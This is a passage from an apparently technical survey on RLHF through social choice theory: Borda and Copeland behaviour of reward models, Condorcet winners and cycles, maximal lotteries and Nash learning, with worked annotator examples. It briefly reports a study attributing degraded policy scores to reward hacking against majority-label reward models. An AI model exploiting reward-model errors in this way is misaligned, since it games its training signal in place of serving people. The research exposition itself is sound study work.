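In both batches *y* ranks above *z*, by 90% to 80% in one and 30% to 20% in the other, but in the merged data *z* ranks above *y*, by 75% to 35%. Borda's own method cannot produce this reversal, because it adds up points from separate ballots. A Bradley–Terry fit cannot produce it either if every batch covers all pairs equally often.

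Ouyang and colleagues had each annotator rank all the responses to a prompt, which gives every pair of responses the same weight. In data from live users, some pairs may count more than others, because the system chooses which two responses each user sees.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Some developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this and treat the disagreement as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. If we replace each pairwise share in the proof with 1 when it is above one half and 0 when it is below, the two numbers for a pair still sum to one, so every step still holds. The sum that determines a response's rank then counts its majority wins, which is its Copeland score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves the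 Borda and Copeland results together in this way.

Their proof relies on a finite minimum, which does not exist when one response wins all its contests, as A does here. The penalty on large scores solves this problem too. With λ = 0.1, the majority labels from the five annotators give scores of about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, although one contest was 60 to 40 and the other was unanimous.

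Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often amounts to Copeland already, because most pairs get only one label, which is always 0 or 1. They offer this to explain why RLHF works so well in practice. The argument is correct about the recorded labels, but those can differ considerably from the population's majorities. Suppose that for each pair of responses in the five-annotator example, one annotator drawn at random supplies the only label. B then wins both its contests 40% of the time, A wins both 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The expected number of wins is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which is twice their Borda scores. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts in effect averages over such draws, which produces the Borda ranking again.

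### From scores to the policy

The exact solution given earlier for the optimised policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score. Training therefore applies a larger factor to responses with higher Borda scores, or with higher Copeland scores if the developer used majority labels.

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often. With the scores fitted to the actual shares and β = 1, the optimised policy produces B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 0.1, it produces B about 95% of the time and A nearly all the rest of the time.

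The order applies to the multiples, not to the final probabilities. If the reference policy produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the same scores with β = 1 raise A to 65% and B to 29%. B has the larger multiple, but A remains the most common response.

### Choosing the loss to get the rule

If the loss and the labels determine the voting rule, a developer could choose the rule first and work backwards to the loss and labels, but the data limit which rules are possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise shares are enough to compute the Borda and Copeland rankings, and the same is true of Kemeny's. Among rules that award points by position, Borda is the only one, up to rescaling, that pairwise shares can determine. Suppose one annotator ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. Every pairwise share is one half, as it would be if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A.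 A rule that counts first places elects B and C in the first case and A and C in the second, so no loss that depends only on pairwise shares can reproduce it.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two losses, one meant to give Kemeny rankings and the other Copeland rankings. Here Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

An and colleagues' Soft Kemeny loss is σ(−Δ/τ), where τ is a small positive number. The loss on a judgment is almost 0 if the scores agree with it and almost 1 if they contradict it, so the total approximates the number of contradicted judgments. They prove that any ranking the best-fitting reward models settle on as τ shrinks to zero is a Kemeny ranking, provided that the reward model can represent one. Otherwise, it contradicts the fewest judgments of any ranking the model can represent.

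Using the loss is harder. If each response has its own free score, the loss approaches the Kemeny minimum as the gaps between scores grow but never reaches it, so training needs some limit on the scores. The loss is also nearly flat for a badly misplaced pair. With τ = 1 and a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, its slope is about 0.007, compared with about 0.99 for the logistic loss. A model that starts with large gaps in the wrong direction may therefore fail to correct them.

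The Soft Copeland loss is

$$-\tanh\!\Big[k\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

where *k* controls how quickly the loss levels off. The proofs establish less here. For one pair considered alone, the best gap favours the majority's choice, but An and colleagues note that the ordinary logistic loss has this property as well. They also prove that, for any fixed set of scores, a smoothed count of wins approaches an exact count. Those wins are contests between the model's own scores, so the theorem does not say that training finds the responses that win among annotators.

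There is reason to doubt that it does. When *k* is large and the penalty negligible, each judgment adds −1 to the total if the scores agree with it and +1 if they contradict it. Minimising the total therefore means contradicting as few judgments as possible, which is Kemeny's rule again. The two rules agree whenever the majorities form a ranking, but can differ when there are cycles.

The experiments used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free score per option and no language model. An and colleagues report that Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner where the majorities were stable, that Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did, and that the logistic loss missed both targets. They report misses even where the preferences came from a single set of utilities. This is surprising because Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all give the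 same order if the shares in those cases rose with the utility gap, as is usual. The misses would then have to come from sampling noise or incomplete optimisation.

An and Du (2026) themselves warn in their review of the wider field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that soft constraints in a loss may fail without anyone noticing. For a developer who wants Copeland's order, the better-proven method is to train on majority labels with the ordinary logistic loss and a small penalty. But this requires several annotators for every pair, whereas the Soft Kemeny loss can use single labels.

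## Condorcet winners: when reward learning passes over the majority's choice

Three of the five annotators in the running example consider A the best response, yet the fitted reward model scores B higher. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that would beat every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks such a response first whenever one exists. Reward learning is not Condorcet consistent because it follows the Borda count. How much this matters depends on how far a collective choice should defer to majorities, and on whether developers can infer what the majority wants from the labels they collect.

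### Three majority requirements

Social choice theorists distinguish Condorcet consistency from two similar requirements:

| Requirement | When it applies | What the rule must return |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consistency | More than half of the annotators rank the same response first | That response in first place |
| Condorcet consistency | One response beats every other by majority | That response in first place |
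| Pairwise majority consistency | The majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking | That whole ranking |

All three requirements apply to the five annotators. Three annotators rank A first, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and the majorities form the ranking A, B, C. The fitted scores give the ranking B, A, C, so reward learning fails all three on this profile.

In some profiles, the Condorcet winner is not the first choice of a majority. Suppose two annotators rank A, B, C, two rank C, B, A, and one ranks B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only one annotator ranks it first. Majority consistency doesn't apply here because no option is the first choice of a majority. A rule that counts first places is majority consistent, yet it would put B last.

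Suppose three annotators rank four responses D > A > B > C, D > B > C > A, and D > C > A > B. Everyone puts D first, so majority consistency and Condorcet consistency both require D to win. But majorities also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all the majorities, so pairwise majority consistency allows any ranking, including those that don't put D first.

A response that most annotators rank first is always a Condorcet winner, since those annotators prefer it to every rival. Condorcet consistency therefore implies majority consistency. It doesn't imply pairwise majority consistency, because it constrains only which response comes first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats pairwise majority consistency as the extension of Condorcet consistency to full rankings. This suits reward models, which score every response.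 In the paper's version for practical models, the rule has to return the majority ranking only when some reward function of the permitted form can produce it.

### How large a majority can lose

Borda can rank another response above the majority's first choice even when that majority is much larger than 60%. Suppose there are *n* responses, a fraction *p* of annotators rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A's Borda score is *p*. B's is 1 − *p*/(*n* − 1), because B loses only to A, and only among the first group. A scores higher than B only if *p* is greater than (*n* − 1)/*n*. With three responses, this threshold is two-thirds. With nine, the most that Ouyang and colleagues' annotators ranked at a time, B scores higher even if 88% of annotators rank A first.

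If every pair of responses carries equal weight, reward learning can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first but can never rank it last. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every other response, so its Borda score is above one half, which is the average across all responses. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every other by majority can never rank first.

### Is it a defect?

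The argument that reward learning goes wrong here has three premises:

1. A majority prefers A to each rival.
2. If a majority prefers one response to each rival, a collective choice should put that response first.
3. The fitted reward puts B first.

In the example, the first and third premises are arithmetic, so the dispute is about the second. One argument for it is that whichever other response a developer picks, more people would prefer A. If a company trained its model to give B and then asked users whether to switch to A, 60% would say yes.

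Suppose the prompt asks about a risky but legal hobby. Response A is a direct answer, B is the same answer with warnings, and C is a refusal. Three annotators want the direct answer and like the refusal least. The other two worry about harm and would rather see a refusal than an answer without warnings.

A defender of Borda can reject the second premise. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability and ranking polarising responses lower. Two annotators rank A last, and none rank B last. Choosing B over A gives three annotators a response one place lower in their rankings and the other two a response two places higher, for a total of four places gained and three lost. This assumes that every place is worth the same. The three may care a great deal about the warnings and the two hardly at all, and comparisons alone don't show whether they do.

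Critics reply that Borda favours bland responses, because a response that everyone moderately approves of can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues cite Balinski and Laraki's book *Majority Judgment* for this objection. In the example, a model trained to follow Borda adds warnings that most of the annotators don't want.

Both descriptions are too simple. Borda can select a response that some people strongly object to. If seven out of ten annotators rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A, then A wins with a Borda score of 0.70 to B's 0.65, even though three people rank it last. A Condorcet winner can also be a bland compromise. In the earlier profile, where only one annotator in five ranks B first, B is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, so an objection to compromise candidates applies to both rules.

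The weakest point in the defence of Borda is that how broadly acceptable a response looks depends on which alternatives the language model happens to generate, as the previous section showed. If the model rarely generated refusals, Borda would pick the direct answer, even with the same annotators and the same preferences. Broad acceptability is a better reason to overrule a majority when the alternatives are options that someone has chosen carefully. Majority rule has a different weakness when a model answers many prompts, because the same 40% of people can be outvoted every time.

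### When every pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues credit RLHF's practical success to the use of a single label per pair of responses. In support, they prove that reward learning satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency when exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even one annotator's answers may form a cycle.

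If every share is 0 or 1, Borda ranks responses by their number of wins, as Copeland does. A response that wins all its contests has *n* − 1 wins, and every other response has at most *n* − 2 because it lost to that winner. If the labels form a ranking, the numbers of wins run *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on down to 0, in the order of that ranking.

The published proof relies on the loss having a finite minimum, but it has none in exactly the case the theorem is about, where one response wins every contest. A convention from Ge and colleagues fixes this. When the loss has no minimum, they accept as output any ranking whose scores can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit.

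Raising the undefeated response's score far above the rest brings its terms in the loss close to zero and leaves all other terms unchanged. If a rival scores as high or higher, at least one of the undefeated response's terms is log 2 (about 0.69) or more. Scores that put a rival on top therefore cannot bring the loss close to its lower limit.

This argument hardly depends on the Bradley–Terry model, since it works with any loss that falls towards zero as the chosen response's lead grows. For labels that form a ranking, the theorem amounts to the fact that a flexible enough model can reproduce labels that don't contradict one another. The result is therefore secure, but it explains little about why RLHF works. A competing explanation, which needs no assumption about labelling, is that Borda already puts the Condorcet winner first when the population's preferences satisfy strong stochastic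 transitivity and there are no ties.

### Copeland RLHF

If several annotators judge each pair and the developer pools their answers, Xiao and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds. They propose a modified loss, which they call Copeland RLHF:

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if a majority prefers *y* to *z* and 0 otherwise. This is the majority-label training from the previous section. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking, the method satisfies all three majority requirements. It also satisfies Pareto efficiency, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. If everyone prefers *y* to *z*, then *y* beats *z* and every response that *z* beats, so *y* has at least one more win than *z*.

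They assume that there are no ties, or that the developer breaks them arbitrarily. A Condorcet winner has no ties of its own, so ties between other responses cannot displace it. But the guarantees require that each response's score can be adjusted freely. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, losses based on majority preferences keep pairwise majority consistency but lose Pareto efficiency.

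Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model should produce responses in proportion to how many people prefer them, rather than always giving the majority's choice. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, the model would give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. When the pairwise shares fit a Bradley–Terry model, the scores determine such a distribution, and the researchers show that reward learning recovers it. When the shares don't fit, they propose dividing the annotators into groups whose preferences do, then averaging the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. For the five annotators, this gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never, the same as picking an annotator at random and giving that person's favourite. Standard reward learning doesn't generally produce this averaged distribution.

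They also claim that every valid division into groups leads to the same distribution. Their proof assumes that a group's distribution is the average of its members' distributions, which isn't generally true. The fifteen annotators described earlier, whose shares fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, are a counterexample. The distribution is 57% A, 29% B and 14% C if they are treated as one group, but 60%, 27% and 13% if each annotator is treated as a separate group. The proposal therefore also needs a rule for choosing the groups.

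### Whose majority the labels record

The one-label assumption requires every pair of responses to have exactly one label. Xiao and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose rankings cover every pair. But if one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot form a cycle, and the recorded "majority" is that one person's opinion. The theorem then guarantees only that a reward model fitted to that prompt alone would reproduce that person's ranking. Drawing one of the five annotators at random would put A first 60% of the time and B first 40%.

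If a separately drawn annotator judges each pair, A wins both its contests even less often, 36% of the time. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts also returns to the Borda order (see the previous section). The theorem covers only the recorded labels for one prompt, so the population's Condorcet winner can still lose.

Majority labels solve this only if enough people judge each pair. Suppose annotators come from a large population with the same preferences as the five, and let *q* be the chance that the majority label on a 60–40 pair matches the population's majority. Everyone prefers B to C, so the label on that pair is always right. A's expected number of wins is then 2*q* and B's is 2 − *q*, so A is ahead only if *q* is more than two-thirds. With three labels per pair, *q* is 0.648 and B still comes first on average. With five, *q* is 0.683 and A is narrowly ahead. Xiao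 and colleagues acknowledge that their modified loss needs significantly more annotators and data.

Not all preference datasets fit the one-label assumption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets that don't. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. But both compare only two responses to each prompt, and with two responses every rule discussed here picks the one with more votes. Borda and the majority can then conflict only when the reward model generalises across prompts.

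Halpern and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe taking the majority vote as common practice when several labels are available. Xiao and colleagues instead base their assumption on OpenAI's published descriptions of its labelling. Developers collect data differently, so these accounts can all be correct, but no single assumption holds for every developer.

A single label could often mislead. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or saw ties. In a manual analysis, the researchers found that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements. If so, most of the dissent that a majority label discards reflects taste or a different reading of the prompt rather than error.

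### Training on majority labels

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on either majority labels or all the individual labels. They measured accuracy on labels from 500 held-out pairs per dataset. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between majority labels and pooled shares, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P.

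| Study | Training data | Test | Majority labels | All labels or shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref | Held-out labels | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Held-out labels | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | MultiPref | RewardBench | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | MultiPref | PPE-P | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Fang and colleagues | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 77.7% | 79.4% |
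| Fang and colleagues | HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.3% | 60.9% |

Neither method is consistently more accurate. With 500 test pairs, the gaps in Zhang and colleagues' results are small enough to be due to chance, and on MultiPref each method scores higher in one of the two benchmarks. These accuracies also don't show whether a model ranks Condorcet winners first. Testing that would require prompts with at least three responses and several judgments of every pair, and the informative prompts would be those where the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ.

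The methods differ more clearly in how confident they make the model. On pairs where annotators largely agreed, Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% when trained on majority labels and 67% when trained on all labels. Fang and colleagues also found larger score gaps with majority labels, and their majority-label models predicted probabilities less accurately on PPE-P.

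That confidence may matter when a policy is trained to maximise the reward. Fang and colleagues optimised a small language model against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and graded the results with a separate, larger reward model. The scores of the policy trained against the majority-label model fell quickly. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Majority labels make a 60–40 preference look unanimous, so the policy can gain as much reward from satisfying narrow preferences as clear ones. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and the grader was also a reward model, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that most people would like the responses less.

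## Condorcet cycles and choosing by lottery

In a Condorcet cycle, majorities prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. Majority requirements then don't determine which response to put first, because whichever one a developer picks, most annotators prefer one of the others. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s, handle such cycles by choosing a response at random with calculated probabilities. Nash learning, a family of training methods, aims to produce the same probabilities.

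### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose nine annotators rank three responses. Four rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Six of the nine prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A.

The cycle appears because the three majorities consist of different people, even though nobody in this group has circular preferences. Each annotator agrees with exactly two of the majorities, and nobody with a consistent ranking could agree with all three. The three majority shares in such a cycle therefore add up to at most 2, so their average is at most two-thirds. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the textbook case that reaches this limit, in which a third of the population holds each of the three rankings. If all three shares were 75%, some individuals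 would need to have circular preferences.

As shown earlier, Bradley–Terry scores cannot fit a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when there is a cycle, no reward can score the majority-preferred response higher in every pair, by any margin, since this would require *r(A)* > *r(B)* > *r(C)* > *r(A)*. If there are no cycles and no ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores in that order meet the condition. Training may still fail to find such scores, as it does with the five annotators in the running example.

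When there are no ties, we can find out whether any cycle exists by checking every set of three responses. Suppose *y*₁ beats *y*₂, *y*₂ beats *y*₃, and so on round a longer cycle. If *y*₃ beats *y*₁, those three form a cycle. If *y*₁ beats *y*₃, we can leave out *y*₂ and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

### Do cycles become inevitable?

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, each of *m* annotators independently draws a ranking of *n* responses, and all rankings are equally likely. If *m* and *n* are both at least three, then

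$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The theorem doesn't give their values, so it doesn't say how likely a cycle is among, say, nine responses.

The result arises because there are many sets of three responses, even though a cycle is uncommon in any one set. Three annotators ranking three responses at random produce a cycle 12 times in 216, or 5.6% of the time. Nine responses contain 84 sets of three, of which about 4.7 are cyclic on average. Fifty responses contain 19,600 sets, of which nearly 1,100 are cyclic on average.

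The assumption that all rankings are equally likely is very strong, because it means an annotator is as likely to put gibberish first as a good answer. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. For three responses, the chance that three annotators produce a cycle falls from 5.6% with equal weights to 0.8% with weights of 9, 3 and 1. The theorem still holds if the weights are within fixed limits, though the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

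But under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks *y* above *z* is λ(*y*)/(λ(*y*) + λ(*z*)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the annotator population has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because the number of annotators is fixed while the number of responses grows. Since the responses' weights stay within fixed limits, adding responses creates many near-ties, which a small sample of annotators can get wrong. If the set of responses were fixed and their weights differed, adding annotators would make the cycles disappear.

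So the theorem does not show that reward models must fail to represent a large population, although Liu and colleagues present it that way. It does apply if the panel itself is the group whose wishes matter. It may also describe training data fairly well, since developers often collect few labels on responses that come from one model and are close in quality. But a cycle among responses of similar quality does little harm, because most people would not mind much which one they got. Cycles caused by groups with different values, like the three groups of Bradley–Terry choosers described earlier, would be more worrying, and the theorem does not show how common such cycles are.

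Liu and colleagues prove a similar result about Condorcet winners. Under the same assumptions, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −½ with three annotators and −0.8 with nine. Multiplying the number of responses by 100 would divide the probability by about 10 with three annotators and about 40 with nine. This result has the same limitation, since any Luce population with distinct weights has a Condorcet winner.

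### Measuring cycles in people and in AI judges

A measured rate of Condorcet cycles among human annotators would be more informative than a theorem about random rankings, but researchers can't get one from common preference datasets. To observe a cycle in a group's preferences, they need several people's judgments on all three pairs among the same three responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two responses per prompt, and in InstructGPT's data one annotator usually ranked all the responses to a prompt.

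Other sources give only a rough idea of how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% were cyclic, but real populations needn't resemble a random mix. They also cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in real-world data, though this doesn't show how often language model annotators produce them.

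The evidence for AI judges is better, though of a different kind. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked each of seven open-weight models to compare the same pairs, using four wordings and both orders of presentation. A "share" here is the fraction of one model's own answers that favour an item. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

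The researchers tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such patterns. They rejected it in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the models remained significantly intransitive even with the wording and order fixed. However, the researchers measured the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity, not how often cycles occur. The five annotators in the running example violate that condition without producing a cycle.

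This finding also concerns individual judges, each of which contradicts itself over repeated answers. Different models could each be consistent and still form a panel whose collective preferences are cyclic, as the nine annotators do. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a single model may behave like a group because its answers draw on several internally consistent orderings. If so, replacing many annotators with one AI judge may not eliminate cycles.

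### Maximal lotteries

The lottery is easiest to define as a game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly drawn annotator says which is better. A player's payoff is the majority margin, the share of annotators who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. For the nine annotators, the payoffs in ninths are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
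|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| C | +1 | −5 | 0 |

A player who always chooses A loses to an opponent who always chooses C, and the other fixed choices fail in the same way. As in rock-paper-scissors, a good player has to randomise. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution *p* whose expected margin is never negative, whatever distribution *q* the opponent uses:

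$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\, q(z)\, \big[P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)\big] \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

When both players use such a distribution, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution always exists. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that researchers who study learning from repeated comparisons call it the von Neumann winner. Ma and colleagues use it to compare AI systems, and they treat every system with a positive probability as a winner.

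The margins in the table determine the lottery's probabilities. B loses to A by 3 and C beats A by 1, so C must be three times as likely as B for the lottery to break even against A. A loses to C by 1 and B beats C by 5, so A must be five times as likely as B for it to break even against C. The probabilities are therefore 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C, and the lottery also breaks even against B. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

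Other methods treat the same annotators quite differently:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to the shares | A and B tie, with C 0.45 lower |
| Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels | All three tie |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C, contradicting 10 of 27 judgments |
| Maximal lottery | A 56%, B 11%, C 33% |

A and B have equal rewards because each has a Borda score of 5/9. If the reference policy produces them equally often, a policy strongly optimized for those rewards will produce each half the time and almost never produce C. A randomly drawn annotator would prefer A to that policy's output 58% of the time.

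The lottery's probabilities are not proportional to support. B is the first choice of three annotators and C of only two, yet C gets three times B's probability. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, even if 49% of annotators would rather have something else. It randomises because each response loses to some other response by majority vote, not to give each group its share.

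### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) turned this game into a way to train language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of annotators who prefer the first. The preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to give each response a single score.

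A preference model also depends less on which responses the developer samples. The Borda winner among the five annotators changed when C became rarer. An ideal preference model would still estimate that 60% prefer A to B, because that share doesn't depend on C. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on limited data may be less accurate on pairs that rarely appear in that data.

The aim is then to find the policy whose worst-case share is highest:

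$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here *P(π ≻ π′)* is the probability that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution is a maximal lottery. This follows because a pairwise share is one half plus half the majority margin, so a policy that maximises the worst-case share also maximises the worst-case margin. The result still holds when some annotators are indifferent, if they choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, the developer has to correct for that, for instance by randomising the order.

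In practice, the language model learns by competing against an opponent:

1. The current policy and the opponent each write a response to the same prompt.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response.
3. An update makes that response more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also enters the update.

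In pure self-play, the opponent is the current policy, so training can cycle. Among the nine annotators, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Averaging over all past policies solves this problem for many algorithms, but storing and running many old copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory and compute.

Munos and colleagues instead propose Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so there is no need to keep the old ones. The proof covers an idealised case in which the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the practical version as a range from self-play to play against a fixed opponent.

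### What the method gains

Without the penalty, Nash learning has the properties of maximal lotteries. It is Condorcet consistent, and Liu and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when there are no ties, the policy produces only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. For example, if three of four responses form a cycle and each beats the fourth, the fourth gets no probability. A member of the Smith set may also get none. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the lottery gives three of them a probability of one third each and the other zero.

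Maura-Rivero and colleagues list two further properties of maximal lotteries, participation and reinforcement. Participation means that annotators cannot do worse by submitting their judgments than by staying away. Reinforcement means that if two groups of annotators would separately get the same lottery, the combined group gets it too. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also note that maximal lotteries are somewhat independent of irrelevant options. The welfare guarantees that Halpern and colleagues credit to Nash learning depend on how strongly people hold their preferences.

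### Experiments

The original Nash-MD experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and had Google's PaLM 2 Large choose between their summaries. The best version of Nash-MD gave the reference policy a weight of 12.5% in the opponent. Its summaries won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF baseline and 59.2% against pure self-play. Self-play won 48.9% of comparisons against RLHF, and a model trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%.

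These numbers suggest that the choice of opponent matters, but they do not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues say explicitly that they did not aim to show this. The two approaches used different learned models of preference, and the researchers had not tuned each method's settings. The judge was also a language model, and summarisation isn't an obvious task in which to look for cycles.

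Maura-Rivero and colleagues designed their experiments around the voting problems. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour from red, green and blue. For each of three artificial populations, they generated 2,048 comparisons, then trained one policy with standard RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play method.

| Artificial population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
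|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | One arbitrary colour, green in the reported run | About 33% each |

The first population is the running example of five annotators, with blue, red and green standing for A, B and C. The results match the theory closely. RLHF chose red, the Borda winner, when green was available, and switched to blue when it was not. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so small chance differences in sampling or training decide which one RLHF chooses.

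The test was very easy, however, with one prompt, three one-word answers and plenty of data on each pair. It shows that a real language model can learn the lottery in a simple case, but not that the method would work with millions of possible essays, most of which nobody has compared.

### What regularisation changes

Practical Nash learning usually keeps a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With β as the strength of the penalty, as before, the objective for the first player becomes

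$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one. At the equilibrium,

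$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$$

where *P(y ≻ π)* is the share of annotators who prefer *y* to a response drawn from the policy itself. Every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, so the exact guarantees no longer hold.

The change can be large. For the five annotators in the running example, A is the Condorcet winner and the unpenalised lottery always picks it. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, solving the equation numerically gives:

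| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With β = 1, B is more likely than A, as in ordinary reward learning. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy, so responses are ranked roughly by the share of annotators who prefer them to that policy's output. This share is a response's Borda score when comparisons come from the reference policy. As β shrinks, penalised Nash learning moves from the Borda order towards the maximal lottery. In this example, A becomes more likely than B once β falls below about 0.43.

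The reference policy can also outweigh a majority when there are only two responses. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, training multiplies the ratio of A to B by *e* to the power 0.1/β. With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 2.7. If the reference policy produced B three times as often as A, B would still be slightly more common after training.

Making β very small can slow convergence and make the equilibrium more sensitive to errors in the estimated shares. In Munos and colleagues' convergence proof, the distance from the equilibrium after *T* updates is at most 8/(β²(*T* + 1)), so cutting β by a factor of ten requires about a hundred times as many updates for the same guarantee. Ma and colleagues show, for a broad class of penalties, that a small change in the payoffs can change the equilibrium only by a limited amount, and that this limit grows as the penalty weakens.

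The unpenalised lottery has no such protection and can change abruptly when a majority flips. If one of the two annotators who rank C, A, B switches to A, C, B, then A beats both rivals and its probability rises from 56% to 100%. Munos and colleagues argue that Nash solutions respond more smoothly than reward learning to changes in the population, and give an example with three groups of nearly equal size. That is true as long as the changes leave the same cycle in place.

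### How much the payoffs matter

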